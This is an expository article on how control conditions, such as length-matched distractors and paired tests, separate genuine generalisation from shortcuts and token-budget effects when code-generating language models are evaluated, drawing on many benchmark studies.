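# Shortcut learning in code generation: how control conditions separate generalisation from token-budget effects

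## What are shortcuts and token-budget artefacts in code generation?

In code generation, a language model writes a computer program, usually from a description in ordinary language. Developers try to improve the programs by rewording the prompt, training the model further, or adding a procedure that runs the code and tries again. Scores may rise after such a change because the model used what the new prompt or training contained, because it had more text to process, more room to write or more attempts, or because it picked up a cue that gives away the answers to the particular set of test problems. Since the score alone cannot distinguish these explanations, experimenters use control conditions, which are comparison runs that keep some features of the change and leave out others.

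### From prompt to test result

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short strings such as a word, part of a word, an operator or a run of spaces. A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A sampling procedure picks one and appends it to the text, repeating until the model produces a stop marker or reaches a length limit. The token count depends on the tokenizer as well as the text. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that adding special tokens for runs of whitespace let OpenAI's early Codex models represent the same code with about 30% fewer tokens. Two documents with equal word counts can therefore have different token counts, which matters when matching their lengths.

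The same work introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems. Each prompt contains a function signature and a docstring, a short description inside the function, and the model writes the body. Unit tests, on average 7.7 per problem, then run the function and check its results. A test suite used this way is called an execution oracle. Chen and colleagues preferred it to comparing the text with a reference solution because many different programs compute the same thing. In their data, some wrong programs resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did.

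An oracle based on tests labels a program correct if it passes them, so it can accept a wrong program when the tests miss the error. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added 80 times as many tests to HumanEval, and the single-attempt pass rates of models at the time fell by up to 19.3%.

The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes. Generating exactly k programs per problem and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues therefore generated a larger number n (200 in their experiments), counted the c programs that passed, and computed for each problem

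$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible selections of k programs that contain no correct program. Suppose n = 5 programs, c = 2 of them pass, and k = 2. Three of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k with the observed success rate p = 0.4, gives 0.64, but it is biased, unlike the formula above. The benchmark score is the average pass@k over all problems.

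### Shortcuts and genuine generalisation

A shortcut is a cue that predicts success on the data at hand but is not part of the task, so a model that relies on it fails once the cue is gone. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea in this form and illustrated it with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere. It had learned location, which fit the training images as well as shape did. The paper also describes rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls until experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint.

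A model has genuinely generalised if it still succeeds on new cases where the task is the same but the shortcut is absent. New cases alone are not enough, because a test set from the same source as the training data contains the same cues, and a model that relies on them will score well.

A lower score on altered cases is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the altered cases may be harder. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) reports a cleaner design. The experimenters planted a signal that agreed with the answer throughout training, broke the link at test time, and counted how often the model's answer followed the signal. Errors that match the signal show which shortcut the model took, which a lower average score cannot do. Models that wrote out their intermediate steps frequently made these errors.

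Training favours easy cues because it adjusts a model to reduce its prediction error, regardless of how the model reaches its predictions. Once an easy cue predicts most of the examples correctly, little error remains to drive the learning of a harder rule. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the architecture, training data, loss function and optimiser together determine which cues are easy.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a version of this for a two-layer network. The correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input predicts it alone, while a third input agrees with the label in nearly all training examples. The network learns to use the third input first, and exponentially fast, which suppresses the learning of the real rule. Its accuracy tends to 100% where the third input agrees with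 the label and to 0% where it disagrees. The proof assumes that the share of disagreeing examples shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. If the share stays constant, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the real rule but also keeps the spurious one. The proof does not show how strong this effect is in a large code model.

Models can learn a cue that is rare in their training data. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, stamped a pattern on a few training images of one class. One to three stamped images among 50,000 or more were enough for image classifiers to associate the pattern with the class.

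Whether code is as vulnerable is disputed. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) argues that code suppresses shortcut learning because no surface correlation can stand in for correct syntax and types. A photograph of a cow has no such hard constraint. The argument is persuasive about whether a program compiles, but less so about whether it performs the requested task, since a program can follow every rule of the language and still solve the wrong problem.

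### What shortcuts look like in code

Suppose a prompt names a function `is_palindrome` but asks for a palindrome check that ignores digits. A model that writes the familiar check from the name alone fails here, though it succeeds whenever the name and description agree. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested reliance on names in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* by renaming identifiers without changing what the program does. They used older models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B. Performance generally fell as the names became uninformative or misleading, and the outputs often moved towards what the misleading names suggested. Their concern is how much weight a model gives a name when the code contradicts it, not the use of names as evidence, since good names help human readers too.

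If a benchmark problem and its answer appeared in the training data, a familiar phrase can trigger recall of the solution. *When Names Disappear* (2025) found that models, most visibly GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, occasionally returned an old output where a new one was correct. This happened far less, and often not at all, once the experimenters had obscured the names in the code. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026), vaguer prompts sometimes turned failures into successes, mainly because they left out names and domain terms that had triggered memorised but incorrect solutions.

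The prompt itself can also contain the answer. In the SWE-bench benchmark, a model repairs real software from an issue, which is a bug report that a user filed on the code-hosting site GitHub. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) found the solution stated outright in the issue or its discussion in 18 cases of the Lite version and 37 of the Verified version. *Agentless* (2024) classified the Lite issues by whether they gave no hint of the solution, described some or all of the steps in words, or included the exact patch. It also found that 5.0% of the issues proposed a fix that did not match the developers' fix.

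Whether such text is a shortcut depends on the task, so an experimenter has to state the task before calling anything a shortcut. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that keeping the text may be valid if the issues a tool will handle in use are equally explicit. If the claim is that the model can work out repairs from ordinary bug reports, the same text changes the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates the general point with pictures of birds, where the background is a spurious cue for classifying birds by their bodies but relevant evidence for classifying them by habitat.

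### Input, output and sampling budgets

A token-budget artefact is a difference in results that comes from how many tokens a model reads, writes or samples, rather than from their content. The input budget is the number of tokens in the prompt. The output budget is the number of tokens the model may generate in one answer, and the sampling budget is the number of answers it may attempt.

Imagine a team that puts a 1,000-token style guide in front of every problem and sees the pass rate rise by four points. The natural conclusion is that the model followed the guide. If 1,000 tokens of unrelated text in the same place produce the same four points, the advice contributed nothing measurable. (Length alone can also lower a score, and then a useful document looks weaker than it is.)

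The usual problem with an output budget is that the limit cuts answers off. Suppose a plain prompt runs with a limit of 300 tokens, and some functions break off before their last line. A new prompt that asks for a plan first runs with a limit of 2,000, because plans take space. The new prompt scores higher, but part of its lead comes from functions that the model could already write and had no room to finish under the 300-token limit.

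The sampling budget has the largest documented effect of the three. The 2021 Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one program per problem and 70.2% with 100. If attempts are independent, a model that solves a problem one time in five has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, chance of solving it at least once in five tries. A repair procedure that allows five tries can therefore score more than three times as high as a single answer, even if the error messages it feeds back don't help.

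For Codex-S, a variant of Codex further trained on correct standalone functions, much of the gain from extra samples came from using the tests to choose among them. The model solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. With 100 samples per problem, at least one passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems. When Chen and colleagues instead selected the sample with the highest average log-probability, without using the tests, that sample passed for 44.5%.

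### Two rival explanations, different controls

A shortcut and a token-budget artefact can raise the same score by the same amount. A shortcut depends on what the tokens contain, while a budget artefact depends on how many there are, so a control that removes one usually leaves the other in place.

| Suspected cause of the gain | What the control changes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Longer prompt | Irrelevant text replaces the document | Token count and position |
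| More room to write | The plain prompt gets the same output limit | The plain prompt's wording |
| More attempts | The plain method gets the same number of attempts | The model and the tests |
| Revealing function name | A neutral name replaces it everywhere | The program's behaviour |
| Answer in the issue text | The experimenter deletes the answer | The bug and the tests |

If a retrieved document happens to contain the benchmark solution, it will beat irrelevant text of the same length by a wide margin. The length control correctly shows that the gain comes from content, but that content is a leaked answer. Conversely, renaming every function in a benchmark cannot show that one method had five attempts and its rival had one.

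### Comparing the conditions

The treatment is the condition under study, here the prompt with the real document. The control is the condition it is compared with, and a confound is anything other than the supposed cause that differs between the two. When a long prompt is compared with a short one, length is a confound.

Code benchmarks allow paired comparisons because they can test every condition on the same problems, so differences in difficulty cancel out. McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs, which are the problems solved under one condition but not the other. If neither condition were better, each of these problems would be equally likely to favour either one. The test gives the probability that a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly as observed.

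*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems. Two methods both succeed on seven and both fail on four. The new method solves eight that the old one failed and fails one that the old one solved. Accuracy rises by (8 − 1)/20, or 35 percentage points, and an eight-to-one split among the nine problems on which the methods disagree has a two-sided probability of about 0.04. The 11 problems on which they agree do not affect that probability. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that, across 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, the paired calculation required a median of 2.15 times fewer test items than the unpaired one.

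An invented experiment with 100 problems and three conditions, or arms, shows what a control adds.

| Arm | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 40% |
| Plain prompt with a length-matched distractor | 50% |
| Plain prompt with the real document | 55% |

The length-matched distractor is irrelevant text with as many tokens as the document, in the same place. Adding the document raises the score by 15 points, which is the gain an experimenter would report without the distractor control. Adding the distractor instead raises the score by 10 points, so the content effect (the result with the real text minus the result with its matched control) is 5 points.

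The data can also support one figure better than the other. Suppose the document fixes 20 problems and breaks 5 relative to the plain prompt, but fixes 9 and breaks 4 relative to the distractor. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.004 for the first comparison and about 0.27 for the second. The second result is compatible with no effect, but also with a useful one.

The correction can also make the estimated effect larger. If the distractor arm had scored 35%, the naive gain would still be 15 points, but the content effect would be 20, because the document's content would have had to offset the harm caused by its length.

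### Where these controls come from

Researchers studying natural language inference worked out much of this logic before code generation became a common use of language models. In that task, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier that never saw the premise. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues to the labels. For example, they often wrote contradictions by adding a word such as "nobody" or "no", and their neutral hypotheses tended to be long. The best model in the comparison that read both sentences scored 86.5% overall but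 72.7% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of baseline on ten datasets and beat guessing the most common label on six. The problem persists when language models replace the crowd workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a classifier trained on SNLI without access to the premises scored 88% on hypotheses from GPT-4, against 72% on SNLI itself.

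A hypothesis-only baseline shows that a dataset contains a usable cue, but not that a given model uses it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tests for this with HANS, a test set built around cases where a suspected rule of thumb fails. One such rule is that a premise implies any sentence made of its own words. The rule gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the second sentence is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". In the MNLI training data, 2,158 examples supported this rule and 261 contradicted it. Four models, including BERT, were almost always right on HANS where the suspected rules gave the correct answer. Where the rules failed, accuracy was mostly below 10%, although chance was 50%. Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain such low scores, because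 a model that was guessing would have scored close to chance.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used a matched control to test probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal representations. A high score may mean that the representation encodes the property, or that the probe memorised the answer for each word. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same probe on those tags, which it could only learn by memorising. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. A linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The real-task scores were nearly identical,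 so without the control there would have been no sign of how much the second probe could achieve by memorising. The content effect in a prompt experiment is likewise the real result minus the result of a control with the supposed active ingredient removed.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agreed that probes need controls but objected that real words are ambiguous, whereas each word in the control task always has the same tag. "Love", for example, can be a noun or a verb. The control task therefore differed from the real one in more than the property under study, a problem that can affect matched controls in general. Later designs fit the control more closely to the suspected cue. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could have scored well by detecting how far along a chain of reasoning a state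 came from. One control therefore gave all states at the same position one random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, so position could no longer explain the difference.

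## Does extra text change the code even when it says nothing?

An experimenter needs a length-matched distractor only if irrelevant text can change a score by itself. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by adding text unrelated to the task to prompts from existing benchmarks, including HumanEval, and comparing the scores.

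### Filler between a function and its instruction

Each prompt began with the evidence, meaning everything the model needs to solve the problem, followed by up to 30,000 tokens of filler and then the question. For HumanEval, the evidence was the function signature with its docstring, and the question was the instruction to write the function. The evidence stayed in one piece at the start, where models find information most easily.

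A model might still lose track of the function in the longer prompt, so Du and colleagues tested this by asking the model to copy out the evidence and the question. They scored a copy as wrong if it differed from the original at all. With 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B copied 89.2% of the HumanEval problems exactly, down from 100% without filler. Its pass rate fell much further, from 57.3% to 9.7%. Even if every failed copy also meant a failed program, lost text would account for only 10.8 points of the 47.6-point drop in pass rate. Mistral-7B copied 91.0% of the problems exactly, up from 81.5% without filler, yet its pass rate fell from 34.8% to zero.

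The copying test shows that the model could still retrieve the text. It is less certain that the model used all of that text while writing the function, because the solving prompt did not ask for a copy. In another experiment, the model first copied the relevant part of a long prompt and then solved the problem from the copy alone. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised Mistral's score with 26,250 tokens of filler from 35.5% to 66.7%. Some of that gain is unrelated to length, since the same procedure also raised the score without filler from 70.6% to 76.2%.

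The content of the essays may distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with whitespace. They put it first between the function and the instruction, and then in front of both so that the two stayed next to each other. Finally, they masked the filler. A language model of this kind processes each token by drawing on earlier tokens, and a mechanism called attention sets the weight of each one. Masking sets the weight of every filler token to zero, so the model uses only the function and the instruction, as in the short prompt, but their position numbers are still 30,000 apart.

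The table gives the change in HumanEval pass rate, in percentage points, from 57.3% for Llama and 34.8% for Mistral.

| Filler | Llama, 7,500 tokens | Llama, 15,000 | Llama, 30,000 | Mistral, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays between function and instruction | −20.1 | −40.9 | −47.6 | −34.8 |
| Whitespace between them | −12.2 | −12.8 | −31.7 | −11.0 |
| Whitespace in front of both | −7.9 | −12.2 | −18.3 | −9.8 |
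| Masked filler between them | −22.0 | −16.5 | −50.0 | −7.9 |

With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama solved 12 problems instead of 94, a loss of 50 percentage points. The paper's text compares this with a loss of 19.4 points for whitespace, but that figure is Llama's loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with whitespace in front. The paper's detailed results for the coding problems give a loss of 31.7 or 18.3 points, depending on where the whitespace was. Masking did more harm than whitespace on any of these figures. Each condition ran only once, and one problem is worth 0.6 points, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

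Larger commercial models of the time were less affected. With 30,000 whitespace tokens between function and instruction, GPT-4o lost 3.1 points on HumanEval (five problems) and Gemini 2.0 lost 1.8. Gemini had lost 11.0 points at 7,500 tokens, so its loss did not grow with length. A Claude Sonnet model lost 4.8 points from a base of 90.2%. On MMLU, however, the same Claude model fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A score that low suggests that the model often gave no answer in the required form, rather than choosing a wrong option.

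### Why masking can hurt more than whitespace

Llama did worse with masked filler than with visible whitespace in the same place, which would be unexpected if masking only removed a distraction. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, gives a likely reason. Masking creates a long jump in the prompt's position numbers, of a kind that never occurs in training. Du and colleagues also link their result to a bias towards familiar positions learned in training.

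Liu tested the idea on small open models with a retrieval task. The prompt stated a four-digit code for some object, such as a river, and the model had to complete a sentence with that code. When Liu surrounded the statement with about 32,000 tokens of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code 96% to 99% of the time. With the same filler masked, it was right 48% to 54% of the time. Length cannot explain that drop, because the visible filler was just as long and barely reduced accuracy.

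The explanation fits Llama's results on HumanEval better than Mistral's, since Mistral lost slightly less with masking than with whitespace. The distance between function and instruction doesn't fully explain Llama's results either, because Llama lost 18.3 points even when the two were adjacent. Liu also reproduced the masking effect on MMLU, where Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B lost 11 to 18 points with 30,000 masked tokens, but had no comparison with visible filler of that length.

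Liu did make this comparison at 4,096 tokens, for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU. The model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with that text masked, and 36.0% with whitespace. Du and colleagues had chosen whitespace as the least distracting filler, but here it lowered the score by far the most. Thousands of consecutive spaces are presumably as unfamiliar to a model as a jump in position numbers.

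None of these fillers isolates the effect of length, because the essays add ideas, whitespace is strange input, and masking disturbs the positions. But an experimenter can find out what a style guide contributed without isolating length. The distractor only needs to reproduce whatever effects the guide has merely by being present, which suggests using ordinary visible text in the same place.

### Irrelevant text and competing text

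Attention also explains why two fillers of equal length can have very different effects. The model gives every token a score, and in Liu's account these scores determine how much of the attention goes to the evidence:

$$\text{share} = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + e^{t_1} + e^{t_2} + \dots + e^{t_n}}$$

Here $s$ is the evidence's score, and $t_1$ to $t_n$ are the scores of the other $n$ tokens in the prompt. Suppose the evidence scores 10 and every filler token scores 0. With a thousand filler tokens, the evidence still gets about 96% of the attention. Adding a single rival token that also scores 10 cuts that share to about half. It would take tens of thousands of filler tokens to have a similar effect, with 30,000 reducing the share to 42%.

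Liu's measurements follow this pattern. When the filler consisted of statements in the same form as the evidence, some giving the same object a different code, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly only 11% to 21% of the time at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Across 126,473 trials on five models, the attention left on the evidence accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' loss, while the logarithm of length accounted for 2% to 8%. Liu did not manipulate attention directly, so the link between attention and loss is a correlation.

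In code generation, a distractor might contain functions with the same name as the target function but a different specification. Its effect would then reflect competition as well as length, which would make the real document look better than it is. For coding agents, *Context Has a Price* (2026) uses random code as a control to separate the effect of the retrieved context's length from that of its relevance.

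In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) varied both the length and the content of prompts across 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They work at Chroma, which develops retrieval for AI applications and so has an interest in showing that long prompts do harm. Their main test hid one sentence in a long text and asked a question about it. The sentence and question stayed the same while the surrounding text grew. Accuracy fell with length in all their experiments, and fell faster when the question was less similar in meaning to the hidden sentence. Adding one sentence that almost answered the question lowered accuracy further, and adding four lowered it more.

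All 18 models also did better when the experimenters shuffled the sentences of the surrounding essays than when they left the essays intact. Shuffled and coherent text on the same topic therefore have different effects as distractors, even at equal length.

None of Chroma's own tests involves writing programs. The closest evidence Hong and colleagues cite comes from an earlier task called Latent List, in which a model works out the result of operations on a Python list. Models did worse when the program was padded with operations that cancelled each other out than when it was padded with print statements. Both kinds of padding leave the answer unchanged, but a model has to follow the cancelling operations to find that out.

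### Long prompts can shorten reasoning

The models in Du and colleagues' experiments answered fairly directly. Many current models first write out long reasoning, with drafts, corrections and checks, and irrelevant text changes how much of it they write. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave models the same problems alone, after a long excerpt from Shakespeare's plays labelled as old data, and after an unrelated problem in the same conversation. The largest reduction in reasoning length was 74%, for Gemini 3 Flash on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond after an unrelated problem. With the Shakespeare text, the largest reduction was about 66%, for gpt-oss-120b on the same questions.

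In these two cases, Gemini's accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%, while gpt-oss-120b's fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. Kimi K2 Thinking was an exception to the shortening. It wrote slightly more on olympiad mathematics problems when they followed an earlier problem than when they were given alone.

For code, Rodionov and colleagues used 1,055 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and kept the irrelevant text within about 30,000 tokens.

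| Condition | Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning tokens | Qwen3.5-27B, accuracy | gpt-oss-120b, reasoning tokens | gpt-oss-120b, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 22,837 | 87% | 10,666 | 89% |
| After long irrelevant text | 17,429 | 85% | 7,173 | 88% |
| After an unrelated problem | 6,222 | 81% | 6,156 | 83% |

Long irrelevant text shortened Qwen's reasoning by 24% and lowered its accuracy by two points. An earlier problem in the conversation shortened the reasoning by 73% and lowered accuracy by six points, although it was not included to lengthen the prompt. The number of irrelevant tokens is evidently not the only factor. Relevance to the subject made little difference in a further test on olympiad problems, where mathematical lemmas and proofs shortened the reasoning about as much as Shakespeare did.

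On MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, a few hundred irrelevant tokens were enough to shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer insertions shortened it by about half. Long irrelevant text made the model's answers 53% shorter with its reasoning mode on, but only 19% shorter with it off.

Most of the missing text was checking that came after the first candidate answer. On MATH-500, Qwen3-32B reached that answer after 797 tokens when it saw the problem alone and after 698 with irrelevant text, a reduction of about 12%. The text after that answer shrank by 36%.

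Rodionov and colleagues ran a resampling experiment to rule out the possibility that shorter traces had simply gone better and needed less checking. They removed the last 64 tokens from reasoning the model had already written and let it write 64 new ones with different amounts of irrelevant text in the prompt. Since the reasoning up to that point was identical, any difference had to come from the prompt. Qwen3-32B ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases without irrelevant text, 26% with 128 tokens of it and 46% with 16,000. Words that usually introduce a check also became rarer. For example, "wait" appeared in 11% of the continuations without irrelevant text and in 5% with 16,000 tokens of it.

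The result varies more across models than this suggests. When Gemma 4 31B continued traces that it had written after long irrelevant text, it finished in 16.1% of cases whether or not that text was in the prompt. An earlier problem in the conversation raised the figure to 32.9%.

Skipped checks seem to cause some of the lost accuracy, but probably not all of it. Rodionov and colleagues took olympiad solutions that models had written after irrelevant text and added a sentence telling the model to check everything again. When they also removed the irrelevant text at that point, Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 71.8%, close to the 72.7% it reached on the problems alone. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose only from 67.8% to 69.3%, compared with 74.5% on the problems alone. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on examples with irrelevant text in the prompt. After this training, 32,000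 irrelevant tokens barely shortened its reasoning (from 2,869 tokens to 2,806) but still lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 from 96.1% to 93.8%.

### Equal inputs, unequal outputs

Two prompts with the same number of tokens can still lead the model to write different amounts of text. Suppose a team gives Qwen3.5-27B either a real programming guide or a distractor of the same length. If the distractor shortens the reasoning to 17,400 tokens and the guide leaves it at 22,800, the model writes 5,400 more tokens with the guide. A higher score with the guide may then come from its advice or from extra checking in the longer reasoning, and the content effect includes both.

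The usual size of this mismatch is unknown. Rodionov and colleagues compared irrelevant text with no text, and the mathematical lemmas they used were on topic but not chosen to help with the problems. They did not test whether a useful document shortens reasoning as much as a useless one. An experimenter can find out by recording how many tokens the model writes under each condition, along with the pass rate.

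A higher output limit would not solve the problem, because the models in *Reasoning Shift* almost always stopped well before their limits of 80,000 tokens or more. Asking for more effort didn't close the gap either. When told to reason as thoroughly as possible, gpt-oss-120b wrote about 14% more on olympiad problems, but irrelevant text still halved its reasoning, from 27,525 tokens to 13,494.

Forcing every condition to write the same amount removes part of the prompt's effect, because the prompt causes the change in reasoning length. A team deciding whether to use the guide will want the full difference in score, including the effect of any extra checking the guide leads to. To claim that the advice itself is useful, though, the team has to show that the gain doesn't come from longer reasoning.

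### When meaningless tokens help

Extra tokens can also raise a score. A model performs a limited amount of computation for each token, so tokens between the question and the answer allow more computation before it answers. Written reasoning might therefore help partly because of its length. To test this, Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), replaced the reasoning with strings of dots. They added dots in steps of five tokens, up to the length of the longest reasoning they had collected for the question. The dots gave no benefit, which is evidence that the benefit of reasoning was not a token-budget artefact.

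Pfau and colleagues, in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), showed that models can learn to use filler. On certain artificial tasks, small models trained specifically to use it did as well with filler as with written reasoning. Without such training, commercial models of that period, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler on ordinary question-answering and mathematics benchmarks.

More recent models often do gain from filler text. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested immediate answers from 13 models, with and without a fixed sequence before the answer, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. Counting raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication and from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic. GPT-5.5 had little room to improve because it already scored 98.5% and 99.8% on these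 tasks. Other models, including GLM-5, showed no significant improvement.

One of their tasks was to count the distinct variables assigned in a short code snippet. All 17 kinds of filler helped Qwen3-235B, but most of the other leading models already did too well on the task to show an effect. Counting variables requires reading code rather than writing it, so the result is better evidence about how filler affects reading code than about how it affects generating code.

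The kind of filler matters here too, sometimes only because it changes the length of the answer. Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems without filler and almost none after lists of animals, fruits or colours. After these lists, it wrote long texts instead of short answers, so the lower score doesn't show that the lists impaired its arithmetic.

The position of the filler also matters. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found gains for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 when the filler came between the question and the answer, but none when it came before the question. With filler after the question, DeepSeek's accuracy on small systems of equations rose from 31.1% to 61.0%. A model processes tokens in order, so it cannot work on a question before reaching it. When Brauer and colleagues replaced the model's stored internal state at the filler positions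 with the state from another problem, the answer shifted towards that other problem's answer, so the model had evidently used those positions for the calculation.

Computation on the question may not be the only reason filler tokens help. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' settings, the gain remained when the tokens had no access to the question.

In prompt experiments, a distractor therefore has to go in the same position as the document it replaces. A document placed after the problem could help merely by giving the model extra tokens to compute over, and a distractor placed before the problem would not control for that. These gains come from experiments that suppressed written reasoning, and Baherwani and colleagues note that they are small compared with what written reasoning achieves on the same problems. A model that already writes 20,000 tokens before its program probably benefits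 less from a hundred more.

Padding can also rule out length as the cause of a gain. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that repeating the prompt improved results in 47 of 70 model-benchmark combinations and worsened none. Because repetition doubles the input, the experimenters also tested prompts padded with periods to the same length. The padding brought no improvement, so the gain depended on what the extra tokens were.

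### Newer models: steady averages, unsteady answers

Studies from 2026 still find losses in long prompts, but not at every length. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), all 26 models tested at both lengths became less accurate when the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Some of this loss may come from competition with text that resembles the answer, since longer contexts of real documents contain more of it. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) added irrelevant text to each item in a batch, which lengthened the average item from 136 to 326 tokens. Success rates stayed broadly similar when the number of items was held constant.

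However, many answers can change even when average accuracy does not. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of invented words made of random letters in front of questions from four benchmarks. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any benchmark, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rose by 8.5 points on GPQA.

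To see what happened to individual questions, Zhang and colleagues estimated the change $\Delta_i$ in the model's chance of answering question $i$ correctly, using ten different filler texts and 20 answers per condition. The ordinary benchmark result is the average of the $\Delta_i$, in which gains and losses cancel. They also averaged the absolute values:

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

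If one question becomes 40 points easier and another 40 points harder, the average change is zero and $\mathcal{I}$ is 40 points. Random sampling alone makes $\mathcal{I}$ positive, so they estimated the sampling contribution from repeated answers without filler and subtracted it. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA, $\mathcal{I}$ was 4.9 points although the average moved by only 0.6, and the worst-affected tenth of the questions lost 12.2 points. Mistral Large 3 lost 53.2 points on its worst tenth. The changes tended to grow with filler length, and more reasoning partly reduced them.

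These were questions with short answers, not programming problems. If code generation behaves similarly, adding meaningless text will produce discordant pairs in both directions, with the model solving some problems it failed without the text and failing others it had solved. A list of problems that a model solved only with the real document would then be weak evidence that the document helped, because random letters would also produce such a list. The list would also differ between models, because Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between the questions that filler affected in one model and those it affected in another.

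## How is a length-matched control built, and what does each kind hold fixed?

Most replacement texts differ from the original document in grammar, layout or subject, as well as in the information under test. An experimenter therefore has to decide which of these features count as part of the document's effect and choose the control accordingly.

### Eight kinds of control

| Control | What it holds fixed | What differs from the real document |
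|---|---|---|
| Whitespace | Token count, position | Everything else, and long runs of spaces are unusual input |
| Random tokens | Token count, position | Word frequencies, grammar, layout, subject |
| Shuffled original text | Vocabulary, position, approximate token count | Word order, grammar, usually layout |
| Coherent off-topic prose | Token count, position, fluent language | Subject, layout, instructional form |
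| Off-topic document in the same layout | Token count, position, headings, instructional form | Subject, and its instructions may conflict with the task |
| Same-domain placebo | Token count, position, tone, general subject | The specific advice under test |
| Labels-only scaffold | Headings, required output format | The instructions under the headings, and the length |
| Real content from another task | Layout, type of content | Fit with the task, and often the length |

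Suppose a programming style guide raises a pass rate. Subtracting the pass rate obtained with random tokens leaves the combined effect of readable English, headings, a programming subject and the advice itself. Subtracting the pass rate obtained with a same-domain placebo leaves a difference much closer to the effect of the advice. A team that runs both controls can see how much of the gain came from features the guide shares with any sensible document about programming.

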